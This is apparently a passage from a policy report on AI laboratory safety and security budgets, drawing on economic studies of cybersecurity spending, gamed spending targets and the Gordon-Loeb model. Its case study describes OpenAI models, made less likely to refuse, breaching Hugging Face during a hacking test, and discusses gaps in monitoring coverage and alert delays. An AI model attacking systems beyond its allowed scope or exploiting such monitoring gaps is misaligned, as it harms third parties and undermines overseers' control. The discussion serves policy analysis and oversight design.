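All 993 firms knew about the guidance, and 384 said they had fully followed it. Those 384 had an average of 15.8 out of 20 possible security measures, while the others had 14.7. In the survey year, 42% of the firms that said they had fully followed the guidance dealt with an incident, compared with 49% of the others. If the guidance reduced incidents only through the 1.1 extra measures, each measure lowered the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points (7 ÷ 1.1). Adjusting for size, industry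 and online activity lowers the estimate to 4.7 points.

For the firms most at risk, adopting a set of six basic measures would reduce the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The measures are strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. The 90% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 2 to 74 percentage points, so a reduction is much better supported than any particular size for it.

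The results may also be biased because firms decided for themselves whether to follow the guidance. Gandal and colleagues interpret following it as a sign of vigilance, but a vigilant firm may also train its staff better. That training would also prevent incidents, making the measures look more effective than they are. The researchers instead expect the method to understate the measures' effectiveness, because some firms probably followed the guidance only after an attack.

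| Problem | Angst and colleagues | Kwon and Johnson (2014) | Gandal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations buy security after a breach | Compared purchases and breaches across years | Separated earlier from later purchases | Used the response to earlier guidance |
| Attackers prefer some targets | Used size only to predict a hospital's group | Adjusted for size, teaching status and IT equipment | Adjusted for size, industry and online activity |
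| Better security detects more | Unsolved; they cite an estimate that organisations discover one breach in ten | Unsolved | Unsolved; the survey also counts failed attacks |
| A few losses are enormous | Counted breaches, not losses | Added estimated costs of disclosure | Could not study losses, since only about a tenth of firms with incidents reported harm |

The last row matters most to a company that fears a single ruinous breach. The company could halve its incidents by blocking common malware and still be just as exposed to the rare attacker who could destroy it.

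### What the money buys

Whether security spending reduces breaches can depend on what an organisation buys and how much of its work is digitised. *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) followed American hospitals over time and found that antivirus and intrusion detection systems reduced breaches by outsiders. Systems that control who can log in reduced breaches by insiders but increased those by outsiders. Overall, security investment reduced breaches at hospitals that had digitised little of their work and increased them at highly digitised ones. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of hospitals in the sample, which may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

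Some spending that improves security is not counted in security budgets. FedScoop's *Legacy IT makes federal agencies less secure, study says* reports that an American federal agency could expect 5% fewer security incidents for every 1% of spending it moved from maintaining old systems to buying new ones. Both are ordinary IT spending, so the move would not change security's share of the IT budget. The finding is an association, and better-run agencies may both replace old systems sooner and have fewer incidents.

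The closest evidence on spending share compares whole industries. *The drivers of cyber risk* finds that financial firms face more attacks than other firms but lose less per incident on average, and attributes the smaller losses to their proportionately greater investment in IT security. That may be right, but banks also have supervisors who check their defences. If banks report more small incidents than other companies, that would also lower their average loss.

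Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, studied a European Central Bank test of how banks would cope with a cyberattack, and found evidence that such scrutiny can reduce underinvestment in security. They argue that banks tend to invest too little because some of the benefit goes to other banks in the same network. This is a good reason for supervisors to care about spending, but it doesn't show how many breaches the extra money prevents.

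Staffing is even harder to link to results. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) examines which security staff firms hire after a breach and whether they hire them to improve security or only to appear to. This hiring happens after the breach, so it can't explain why the breach occurred.

### Measuring safety at AI laboratories

Repeating these studies at AI laboratories would require a common measure of safety results, which the laboratories don't have. Counting incidents would favour laboratories that don't look for them. If two laboratories each had 30 serious incidents, but one monitored all of its models and the other monitored only a tenth, the first might report 30 and the second three. Incident counts also can't cover the harms that worry people most, such as an AI takeover, because those haven't happened.

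There are also too few laboratories to measure the effect of spending statistically. With 993 firms, the Israeli study could barely distinguish the effect of six basic measures from zero. A similar study of five laboratories would have a margin of error about 14 times as wide, so even a very large effect would be undetectable. That leaves case studies of single incidents, which are better at showing how a failure happened than how spending affects the number of failures.

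In one such case, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that, for the test, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

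OpenAI had monitoring at the time, but it did not cover all training and inference with tools. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated the monitoring on models in internal use and on reinforcement learning runs with its most advanced models. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

The hacking test had some of the features OpenAI used to identify risky work, since it gave very capable models a chance to attack computer systems. OpenAI didn't say in its August post whether it was monitoring that test, but its new monitoring rules cover such tests, which suggests that evaluations had been a gap. The failure therefore suggests that OpenAI made a mistake in where it directed its effort, and it may also have put in too little.

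A larger budget might have closed the gap. If monitoring costs roughly 20% of the cost of the work it covers, as at OpenAI, a laboratory with 100 units of risky work and a monitoring budget of 10 units could watch half of the work thoroughly or all of it with cheaper checks. With another 5 units, it could extend monitoring to tests it had left out, but if it spent them on watching the same half more closely, those tests would be no safer.

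Wider monitoring might not have prevented the breach either. Under the new system, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A fast model could do a lot of damage in that hour. Stronger barriers between the test and the internet might have worked better, and OpenAI has since added them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a package of security, monitoring and alignment changes, so even after a year without another breach, it would be unclear which of them had helped.

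One case is not enough to establish whether a larger budget would have prevented the breach. People also study this case because something went wrong. Other laboratories may have left the same kind of test unmonitored and had no breach, and their spending would look sensible by comparison.

### Total, make-up or timing

For ordinary companies, what security money is spent on probably predicts results better than how much is spent. In the hospital studies, effects differed by technology and type of hospital, and incidents at the federal agencies varied with IT spending that security budgets don't include. The evidence on timing favours buying security before a breach, but it comes mainly from one study of hospitals whose data are now well over ten years old.

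Total spending still matters, because a company with no money for security can't buy the right measures. The Israeli study is the best evidence that having more security measures helps. It can't show that the six basic measures matter more than others, because firms with all six also had about five more measures in total than firms without them. Gandal and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about particular measures.

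The retailer's CISO could use these findings without knowing any competitor's budget. Only 37% of the Israeli firms had all six basic measures, which the researchers describe as relatively easy to adopt. If the retailer lacks two-factor login or still runs software its maker no longer supports, fixing that is a better reason to spend the first part of the extra $2 million than the IANS average is. The board should ask what the rest of the money would buy.

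An AI laboratory can check the same basics, but the studies provide much less evidence about protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, and none about whether alignment research works. Nobody has shown that the share of its budget a laboratory spends on either is related to the results.

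## What happens when a share becomes a target

No government appears to have rewarded or punished an AI laboratory for the share of its budget that goes to safety, so nobody has seen how laboratories would respond. Economists have studied targets of this kind that governments set for Chinese manufacturers, large Indian companies, American health insurers and American nursing homes. In all four cases the figure the government counted went up, but often in ways the government had not intended.

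### Chinese companies that relabelled costs as research

China lets companies pay much less tax if they spend a minimum share of their sales revenue on research and development (R&D) and meet some other conditions. Before 2008 the minimum was 5%, and qualifying companies paid 15% of their profit in tax instead of 33%. In 2008 the government lowered the general rate to 25% and set three minimums: 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales of up to 200 million, and 3% for larger ones.

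Falling just short of the minimum is expensive. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and R&D spending of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. It pays 25 million yuan in tax. If it reports another 1 million of R&D, its tax bill falls by about 10 million. It could do this by spending another million on researchers or by relabelling a million of its existing office costs as R&D.

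Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many companies reported an R&D share just above the minimum the tax cut required for their size, and hardly any clustered at the minimums for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies already paid low taxes before 2008 and began to cluster at 3% only after they lost that privilege, so the tax rule almost certainly caused the clustering.

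Chinese accounting rules helped Chen and colleagues to detect relabelling, because companies record R&D as part of their administrative expenses. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the minimum, when they should have stayed about the same if companies had only bought more research. At large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Some companies may have moved money from offices to research, or found research they had not counted before. When the researchers assumed that these changes explained a quarter of the drop, most of their estimates hardly changed.

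According to their model, companies that raised their R&D share to qualify had relabelled an average of 24.2% of the R&D they reported. The relabelled portion ranged from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4% at the median company.

The 24.2% is a share of total reported R&D, not of the increase. If a company with typical values for both estimates reports 30 million yuan of R&D, about 7.3 million is relabelled and 22.7 million is real, up from 19.5 million before. Reported R&D has risen by 10.5 million, but only 3.2 million of that is new research, so the reported increase is more than three times the real one.

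The programme may still have been worthwhile. Chen and colleagues estimate that it slightly reduced overall welfare if the benefits of research stayed within each company, but increased it if other companies learned as much from that research as earlier studies suggest.

Audits probably kept relabelling down. Companies had to apply for the lower tax rate and go through a special audit, so officials could concentrate on the applicants. In the researchers' simulations, an ordinary tax credit for all R&D is much cheaper than the Chinese programme if nobody relabels, but more expensive if companies relabel 24% of what they report. A regulator of AI laboratories would have an advantage because it would need to audit only a handful of companies.

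Chinese companies do not seem to have understated their sales to raise their R&D share. Tax officials had records of the companies' transactions with other businesses, so reporting false sales was risky. Similarly, chip suppliers and cloud companies could help an auditor check how much compute an AI laboratory has, but they don't know what each experiment is for. A laboratory that wanted to exaggerate its safety share would therefore be more likely to overstate its safety compute than to understate its total compute. The auditor could look for the pattern Chen and colleagues found. If safety research rises from 6% to 10% of compute just as product testing falls by four percentage points, and the same people are running the same experiments, the laboratory has probably relabelled them.

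Relabelling is likely to be easier at an AI laboratory than at a manufacturer, because work such as instruction training improves both the product and its safety. A laboratory could count this work as product development one year and as safety the next without falsifying any record. OpenAI later described its compute promise as covering safety efforts across the company, and a category that broad leaves a lot of room for relabelling.

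A regulator might respond by counting only work that improves a model's results on safety tests. But a more capable model may do better on a test of truthfulness simply because it knows more facts. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such a gain in general ability as progress on safety. A better check would compare models of similar general ability, some trained with the supposed safety method and some without it.

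### Indian companies that cut back to the minimum

India requires companies above certain size or profit limits to spend at least 2% of their average profit over three years on social causes such as education, health and the environment. The rule took effect in the financial year ending in March 2015. Like South Korea's security rule, it lets companies explain why they have spent less.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared spending before and after the rule at 55 of India's 100 largest companies. The 45 companies that had spent less than 2% of their profit raised their average from about 0.8% to 1.5%. The ten that had already spent 2% or more cut theirs from about 2.7% to 2.2%.

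Those ten companies had spent 16.4 billion rupees, more than the other 45 combined. Their cuts of 3.4 billion offset 40% of the 8.5 billion that the others added, but total spending still rose by about 16%.

Ten companies are a very small sample, and there was no comparison group because the rule covered every large company. Companies that spend an unusually large amount one year also tend to spend less the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether the companies were merely drifting towards the earlier average of about 1%. If so, those between 1% and 2% should have cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. This test left out the ten highest spenders, so it can't show why they cut back. The better evidence is that many companies moved to almost exactly 2%, some from above and some from below.

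One possible reason is that generous companies no longer stood out. Dharmapala and Khanna give the example of a good company that spends 4% while bad ones spend nothing. Once the bad ones have to spend 2%, the good one might need to spend 8% to stand out as much as before, and may decide that this is too expensive. A senior executive of an Indian conglomerate, quoted in Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), said that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance".

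Companies may also have come to treat the 2% as enough. Dharmapala and Khanna compare this with a 1993 American law that let companies deduct no more than $1 million of an executive's pay from their taxable income, with an exception for performance-based pay. Some companies then raised their chief executives' salaries to $1 million.

However, the Indian rule made a large difference to companies that had spent nothing. In a broader sample, companies covered by the rule became about 33 percentage points more likely to spend anything on social causes. That estimate counts companies that reported no figure as having spent nothing, so better reporting may account for part of the increase.

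Even so, only about a third of 53 large companies with usable data spent the full 2%. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, often a vague one. Several said they had not had enough time to find worthy causes. AI laboratories could have the same difficulty if a government suddenly required them to multiply their safety budgets.

A low minimum for AI safety spending might also lead the most careful laboratories to cut back, though no data from laboratories support this prediction. Suppose two laboratories of equal size give 10% and 2% of their compute to safety, and a government sets a minimum of 5%. If the first cuts its share to 7% and the second raises its share to 5%, their combined safety compute stays the same. The effect on people's safety would depend on which laboratory has the more dangerous models.

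The comparison with India only partly holds. Social spending mostly benefits outsiders, whereas safety research can prevent accidents that would hurt the laboratory. Some employees would also object to cuts to safety spending, and may have joined because of the laboratory's safety work. But a laboratory that spends partly to look more responsible than its rivals would lose some of that advantage once every rival could claim to meet the legal standard.

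A government could forbid laboratories from reducing their safety share from one year to the next. This would stop a careful laboratory from falling back to the minimum, but it would also make every increase permanent. A laboratory considering a large but temporary safety project might then decide not to start it.

### American insurers that let costs rise

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-group markets, and 85% in the large-group market. If they spend less, they must refund the difference to customers. The rule was meant to lower premiums by limiting how much insurers could keep for administration and profit.

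Suppose an insurer collects $100 from a customer and pays $72 in claims. Under the 80% rule it must refund $8, so it keeps $20. It would also keep $20 if it paid $80 in claims and refunded nothing. The insurer therefore gains nothing by bargaining a hospital bill down from $80 to $72, and bargaining costs money. It could instead lower the premium to $90, so that $72 equals 80%, but it would then keep only $18 per customer.

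Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually spent less than the minimum share of premiums on claims with insurers that had already met it. In the individual market, the first group had averaged about eight percentage points below the minimum. After the rule took effect, its share rose by about seven points more than the comparison group's.

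Most of this rise came from higher claims, which were about 7% higher on average over the three years, and about 11% higher in 2013, than expected from earlier trends and the other insurers' claims. Premiums may have fallen slightly at first, but there was no lasting reduction. In the group market, claims rose by about 2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Relabelling can't explain most of the increase in the individual market. Insurers could count some spending on better care as claims, but that spending made up only about 1% of premiums. More likely, insurers offered more generous coverage or made less effort to control costs. Administrative spending seems to have fallen at the affected insurers, which is some evidence that they made less effort to control costs, but the data on this begin only in 2010.

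The rule may still have helped patients. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the extra claims spending had probably lowered customers' out-of-pocket costs. Customers also received nearly $2.8 billion in refunds by the end of 2015. Cicala and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra spending bought better coverage and how much went to higher prices for doctors and hospitals, so they drew no conclusion about overall welfare.

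A minimum safety share could similarly weaken an AI laboratory's incentive to make its safety work cheaper. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory with $15 billion of compute spending has to spend 25% of it, or $3.75 billion, on safety, and spends $1.5 billion of that on monitoring. Its engineers then find a way to monitor the models equally well for half the money. The minimum prevents the laboratory from using the $750 million saved for anything it likes, so it has to spend the money on other safety work or keep running the expensive version. A manager with no other safety project ready may well keep the expensive version.

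Spending to meet a minimum share would waste less money at a laboratory than at an insurer if the laboratory had good safety research waiting for compute. The risk of waste is greatest when the minimum rises faster than the laboratory can hire people and plan experiments. No laboratory has had to meet such a minimum, so the amount of waste is unknown.

The insurers' response also matters to people who want a safety minimum to slow capabilities research. The government had hoped insurers would lower their premiums (the denominator), but they mostly raised their claims (the numerator). An AI laboratory could do the same by buying more chips. Suppose it spends $1 billion of a $10 billion compute budget on safety and has to reach 25%. If it adds $2 billion of safety compute, its share becomes $3 billion out of $12 billion, and it still has $9 billion for everything else. A minimum share would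 slow capabilities research only if the laboratory couldn't get or afford more compute.

### Nursing homes that hired less skilled staff

Minimum staffing rules for American nursing homes are based on hours of care per resident rather than a share of spending, but they create a similar temptation to buy the cheapest thing that counts. Chen and Grabowski (2014) studied such rules in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average, but a larger proportion of those hours came from nurse aides and a smaller proportion from registered and other professional nurses. The homes also cut staff who did not care for residents directly and whose work therefore did not count towards the minimum.

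A home might do this to save money. Suppose it provides 60 hours of care a day from professional nurses at $40 an hour and 240 hours from aides at $20 an hour. A new rule requires a total of 315 hours a day. Adding 15 hours from professional nurses would cost $600 a day, and adding 15 hours from aides would cost $300. But if the home cuts 10 hours from professional nurses and adds 25 from aides, it reaches 315 hours for only $100 more a day. Professional nurses' share of the hours then falls from 20% to about 16%.

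Despite these substitutions, the homes received fewer citations for severe deficiencies, and some health conditions that require intensive nursing improved. On these measures, the additional hours apparently did more good than the changes in staff did harm. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, lists a March 2026 study of state staffing rules from 2010 to 2023. Its title reports higher staff levels and minimal effects on finances and closures.

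AI laboratories could make similar substitutions if a rule counted only compute. A laboratory could run the same automated safety tests many more times, which takes few people, and move its most experienced safety researchers to a new product. Safety's share of compute would rise, but fewer people would be able to understand the results. If the rule counted chips regardless of quality, the laboratory could also give its safety teams the oldest ones, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team.

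If a rule were based on headcount, renaming teams would be the easiest way to comply. Suppose a laboratory with 4,000 employees has 136 people in safety, or 3.4%. If it renames a 200-person reliability team "Safety and Reliability", an outsider who counts job titles will find 336 people, or 8.4%. Published headcounts could encourage renaming even without a law, since journalists and job applicants read them. These are predictions, because no public data show that a laboratory has changed its staffing or team names to improve such a figure.

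A spending minimum could also lead laboratories to cut work it doesn't count, as nursing homes cut uncounted staff. Several of the proposed minimums cover AI safety but not the protection of model weights, so a laboratory that had to find money for safety research quickly could take it from the security team. It would then meet the minimum while making its models easier to steal.

A rule can limit such substitutions by setting separate minimums. Penn LDI describes a US Senate bill that would restore minimum staffing requirements for nursing homes and also require them to have a registered nurse on site at all times. A government could likewise set separate minimums for safety researchers, safety compute and security. But each added minimum would leave a laboratory less freedom to choose what it needs, and the government would have to know the right mix in advance.

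### When a distorted minimum is better than none

Military spending shows that a crude target share can accompany a large real increase and still encourage governments to be generous in what they count. In 2014, NATO members agreed to move towards spending 2% of their economic output on defence within a decade. Only three met that share at the time, but by 2025 all members with armed forces expected to meet it. The target gave governments a number they could use to justify spending at home, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine was surely a stronger reason to spend more.

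In 2025 the members agreed on a new goal of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. A country that already spends 2% on core defence and 1.5% on qualifying roads, ports and networks can report 3.5% in total without any new spending, but the separate minimum for core defence limits how much it can gain from a wide definition. A rule for AI laboratories could use the same structure, with one minimum for research that clearly serves safety and another for a wider category that includes work on making products reliable.

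Whether a distorted minimum is better than none depends heavily on how much compute the laboratories already give to safety. The table below shows four hypothetical laboratories of equal size that must give it 10% of their compute. In this example, laboratories below the minimum can relabel up to 24% of what they report, as the Chinese companies did on average, and laboratories above the minimum cut back to it.

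| Real safety share before | Reported share after | Real share after | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 7.6% | +5.6 points |
| 5% | 10% | 7.6% | +2.6 points |
| 8% | 10% | 8% | None |
| 12% | 10% | 10% | −2 points |

The average real share rises from 6.75% to 8.3%, despite the relabelling and the cut at the most careful laboratory. If two laboratories had started at 8% and the other two at 12%, the average would have fallen from 10% to 9%. The rule can therefore harm an industry that already takes safety seriously, even though it can help one that neglects it.

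The little that is known about AI laboratories suggests that they start well below most of the proposed minimums. The best available figure is from Anthropic, which spent 6% of its research compute on safety in one week of July 2026. To report 25% without doing any more safety research, a laboratory that spends 6% would have to relabel other work as safety for the remaining 19 percentage points, or 76% of the reported total. The Chinese companies at the ninetieth percentile relabelled only 42%, but they faced audits and possible punishment. A laboratory that could write its own definition of safety might well reach 76%.

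If the laboratory relabelled 42%, its real safety share would still rise from 6% to 14.5%. This increase is a strong argument for a minimum share if extra safety research is valuable and the laboratory can find competent people to do it. The argument is much weaker if most of the additional compute goes to repeating old tests, which an auditor would have to count as real safety work.

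## Working out a budget from risk or from a required result

None of the proposals for what share AI laboratories should spend on safety is based on a calculation of how much harm the money would prevent. For security, the standard method in economics is to compare each extra dollar of spending with the expected loss it prevents, and to stop when an extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss.

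### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this idea into a formula. Let v be the probability of a breach if a company spends nothing extra on security, S(z, v) the probability after it spends z dollars, and L the loss from a breach. (They also allow for the chance that nobody attacks, which they include in L.) The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

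net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The budget depends on how quickly spending lowers the probability of a breach. One of the functions Gordon and Loeb use for this probability is S = v/(az + 1), where v is the probability before the spending, z is the amount spent, and a measures how well the spending works. If a is 1 per million dollars, the first million halves the probability, and it takes another two million to halve it again.

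With this function, an extra dollar removes avL/(az + 1)² dollars of expected loss. The best budget is the one at which this equals exactly one dollar, so az + 1 = √(avL), and

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Suppose a breach would cost $100 million and has a 50% chance of happening without extra security. The best budget is about $6.1 million, which cuts the risk to about 7%. The sixth million lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, worth $1.2 million. The seventh would lower it by 0.9 points, worth about $0.9 million, slightly less than it costs.

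If the loss doubles to $200 million, the best budget rises by less than half, to $9 million. Suppose a company facing the smaller loss has an IT budget of $60 million, and a company facing the larger loss has one of $120 million. Their best security budgets are about 10% and 7.5% of their IT budgets, so the larger company would overspend if it copied the smaller one's percentage.

A fixed share would suit both companies if each dollar achieved half as much at the larger one, because halving a while doubling L exactly doubles the best budget. That might happen if the larger company also has twice as many systems to protect. This may be roughly true of two chains of shops, but it is less likely for model weights, which can become far more valuable without becoming harder to protect.

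| Change to the example | Best budget | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.1 million | 12% |
| Loss twice as large | $9.0 million | 9% |
| Loss twice as large, security half as effective | $12.1 million | 12% |
| Security a tenth as effective | $12.4 million | 25% |
| Security a fiftieth as effective | Nothing | 0% |

The last two rows show why the formula is hard to use. If security is less effective than the company thought, the company should spend more, until security becomes so ineffective that it should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities, and that large losses are also hard to estimate. The effect of spending is equally hard to estimate. In the Israeli study of 993 firms, the estimated benefit of six basic measures ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points.

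The model also shows that a high risk does not by itself justify a high budget. Gordon and Loeb give a second function, S = v^(az + 1), under which very vulnerable data are extremely expensive to protect. In their example with a loss of $400,000, security is worth buying only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. A company trying to sell a division may have so many possible leaks that monitoring everyone who knows about the sale would cost more than it saves.

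### When the 37% ceiling holds

The model's best-known result, which Gordon and Loeb proved for both of their functions, is that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without extra spending. In the first example that loss is $50 million, so the ceiling is $18.4 million, three times the best budget. For the function used in that example, the true maximum is 25% of the expected loss.

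*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the result to every case in which each extra dollar removes at most the same proportion of the remaining risk as the dollar before. (The remaining risk is then a log-convex function of spending.) This holds, for example, if a company can choose among many independent defences, each of which stops a fixed proportion of attacks, and buys the best-value ones first.

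To prove this, let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. The last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is 1/R of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion of the loss remaining at the time, so the expected loss before any spending must have been at least R × e^(z/R). The budget divided by that original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), and x × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e.

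The ceiling fails when the last dollars spent reduce the expected loss the most. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical assumption about smoothness brings the figure close to 100%. Suppose a company can eliminate an expected loss of $50 million by spending $45 million, and each dollar reduces the loss by the same amount. Every million spent then saves $1.11 million, so the company should spend the full $45 million, or 90% of the expected loss.

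An AI laboratory could easily face a problem like this. If it cuts nine of the ten network links to the computers that hold its weights, a thief can still use the tenth, so cutting the last link may matter more than cutting the other nine. Large fixed costs, such as a separate building, can also push the best budget above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge.

The model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas a spy chooses targets and methods. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. The defender's best budget can then be as large as the entire potential loss, and it can jump from nothing to a very large amount after a small change in vulnerability. This is presumably because a strong enough defence makes the attack unprofitable, so the attacker gives up.

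Despite these exceptions, the ceiling has become a rule of thumb. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents and concludes that a budget above a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". That conclusion is too strong, because nobody has shown that these controls satisfy Lelarge's condition. The book argues more convincingly that an organisation cannot know what controlling its agents is worth if it cannot reconstruct what they did.

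### Harm to outsiders

Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own loss. Suppose the breach in the first example also costs customers and other outsiders $300 million. The best budget for the company and outsiders together is then $13.1 million, more than twice the $6.1 million that is best for the company alone. If outsiders lost $1.9 billion, the best joint budget would be $30.6 million, above the $18.4 million ceiling the company would calculate from its own losses.

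Companies on the same network have this problem even when nobody steals customer data, because a virus on one company's computers can spread to the others. In Lelarge's model of such a network, self-interested companies always protect themselves less well than would be best for all of them.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes. They assume that a company cares only about average losses, which makes little sense if one loss could destroy it, and they write that their economic model is not meant for national assets. Their formula can therefore help an AI laboratory decide how much to spend against payroll fraud or ransomware, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend protecting an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

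### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of roughly $10 million per life that US government agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head.

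In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. AI either kills everyone at the end of a period of about ten years or never does. Spending lowers the probability, but each dollar achieves less than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

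s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of just 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's main estimate is much higher because he assumes that spending is more effective. He supposes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

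| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Twenty years until the danger instead of ten | 10.2% |
| Some value placed on future people | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With his main assumptions, the first dollar spent brings about $3 of benefit. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, that dollar would bring about 60 cents of benefit and would not be worth spending.

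The results therefore depend mostly on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and no evidence establishes that number. Jones chose the ranges himself, so the 65% doesn't mean that large spending has a 65% chance of being right. On the other hand, his main estimate of the risk is low compared with the median in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. He also gives no weight to future generations in that estimate. He makes a strong case that even a small risk could justify very large spending, but only if there are effective ways to spend the money.

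Jones's percentage is a share of a country's GDP and reflects the value of everyone's lives, including those of the many people with no stake in the company, so a laboratory can't use it as its own safety share. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. That is over 15 times the revenue of the hypothetical laboratory from the first section. If that laboratory owned 5% of the country's AI computers and had to pay the same share of the total, it would owe $15.5 billion, slightly more than it spends on compute.

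The model also does not specify who should pay or what the money should fund. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research. He compares his estimates with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States lost when people stayed at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, so by his reckoning the cost of slowing down AI could also count as spending. A laboratory that delayed an AI model would then be contributing even if its safety budget did not change.

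Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He described the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to continue and so sees little point in slowing down alone. His calculation is a stronger reason for governments to raise money or change those incentives than for demanding a particular share from one company.

### Requiring a result instead of an amount

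A rule can also specify what a laboratory must achieve and let it work out the cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a security standard that required protection against theft of model weights by non-state attackers. The standard came with an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic had to apply it to any model that it could not show was below the capability level that triggered it. This burden of proof was sensible, because a company that tested its models carelessly could not use the lack of evidence as an excuse to avoid the standard.

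When Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February, it reported that the old version had pushed it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that it had met the standard at a reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). This is the company's own assessment, but outsiders can at least test the filters.

The same announcement describes two problems. The first is that Anthropic found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The second is that one company might be unable to meet the stricter standards Anthropic had planned. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".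 RAND expects it to require help from national security agencies, so no budget share could solve this problem.

Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Another company might do it anyway, since the easiest way to game a required result is to weaken the requirement, for example by leaving out the most capable attackers. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public, non-binding goals that Anthropic grades itself on. This is more honest than leaving a promise in the policy that the company does not expect to fulfil, but it gives outsiders less to enforce.

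A company can describe how it meets a required result in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people already use safety cases. A safety case for a model's weights might list every way to reach them, the defence on each route, and the results of attempts to get past that defence. The security budget is then the cost of the defences the argument relies on.

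Safety cases work less well for alignment than for security. Hired hackers can try to steal the weights, and if they fail, that is evidence that the defences work. No comparable test can show that a model will never act against its developers, so the case has to rely more on judgement. A company also writes its own case, and can leave out a danger or choose a friendly reviewer. Reviewers can guard against this only if they have the time, access and authority to run different tests and reject the case.

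A rule's scope matters as much as its strictness, because a company could meet a strict standard for every product and still have its worst accident in a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to comply with European and Californian law, covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not released.

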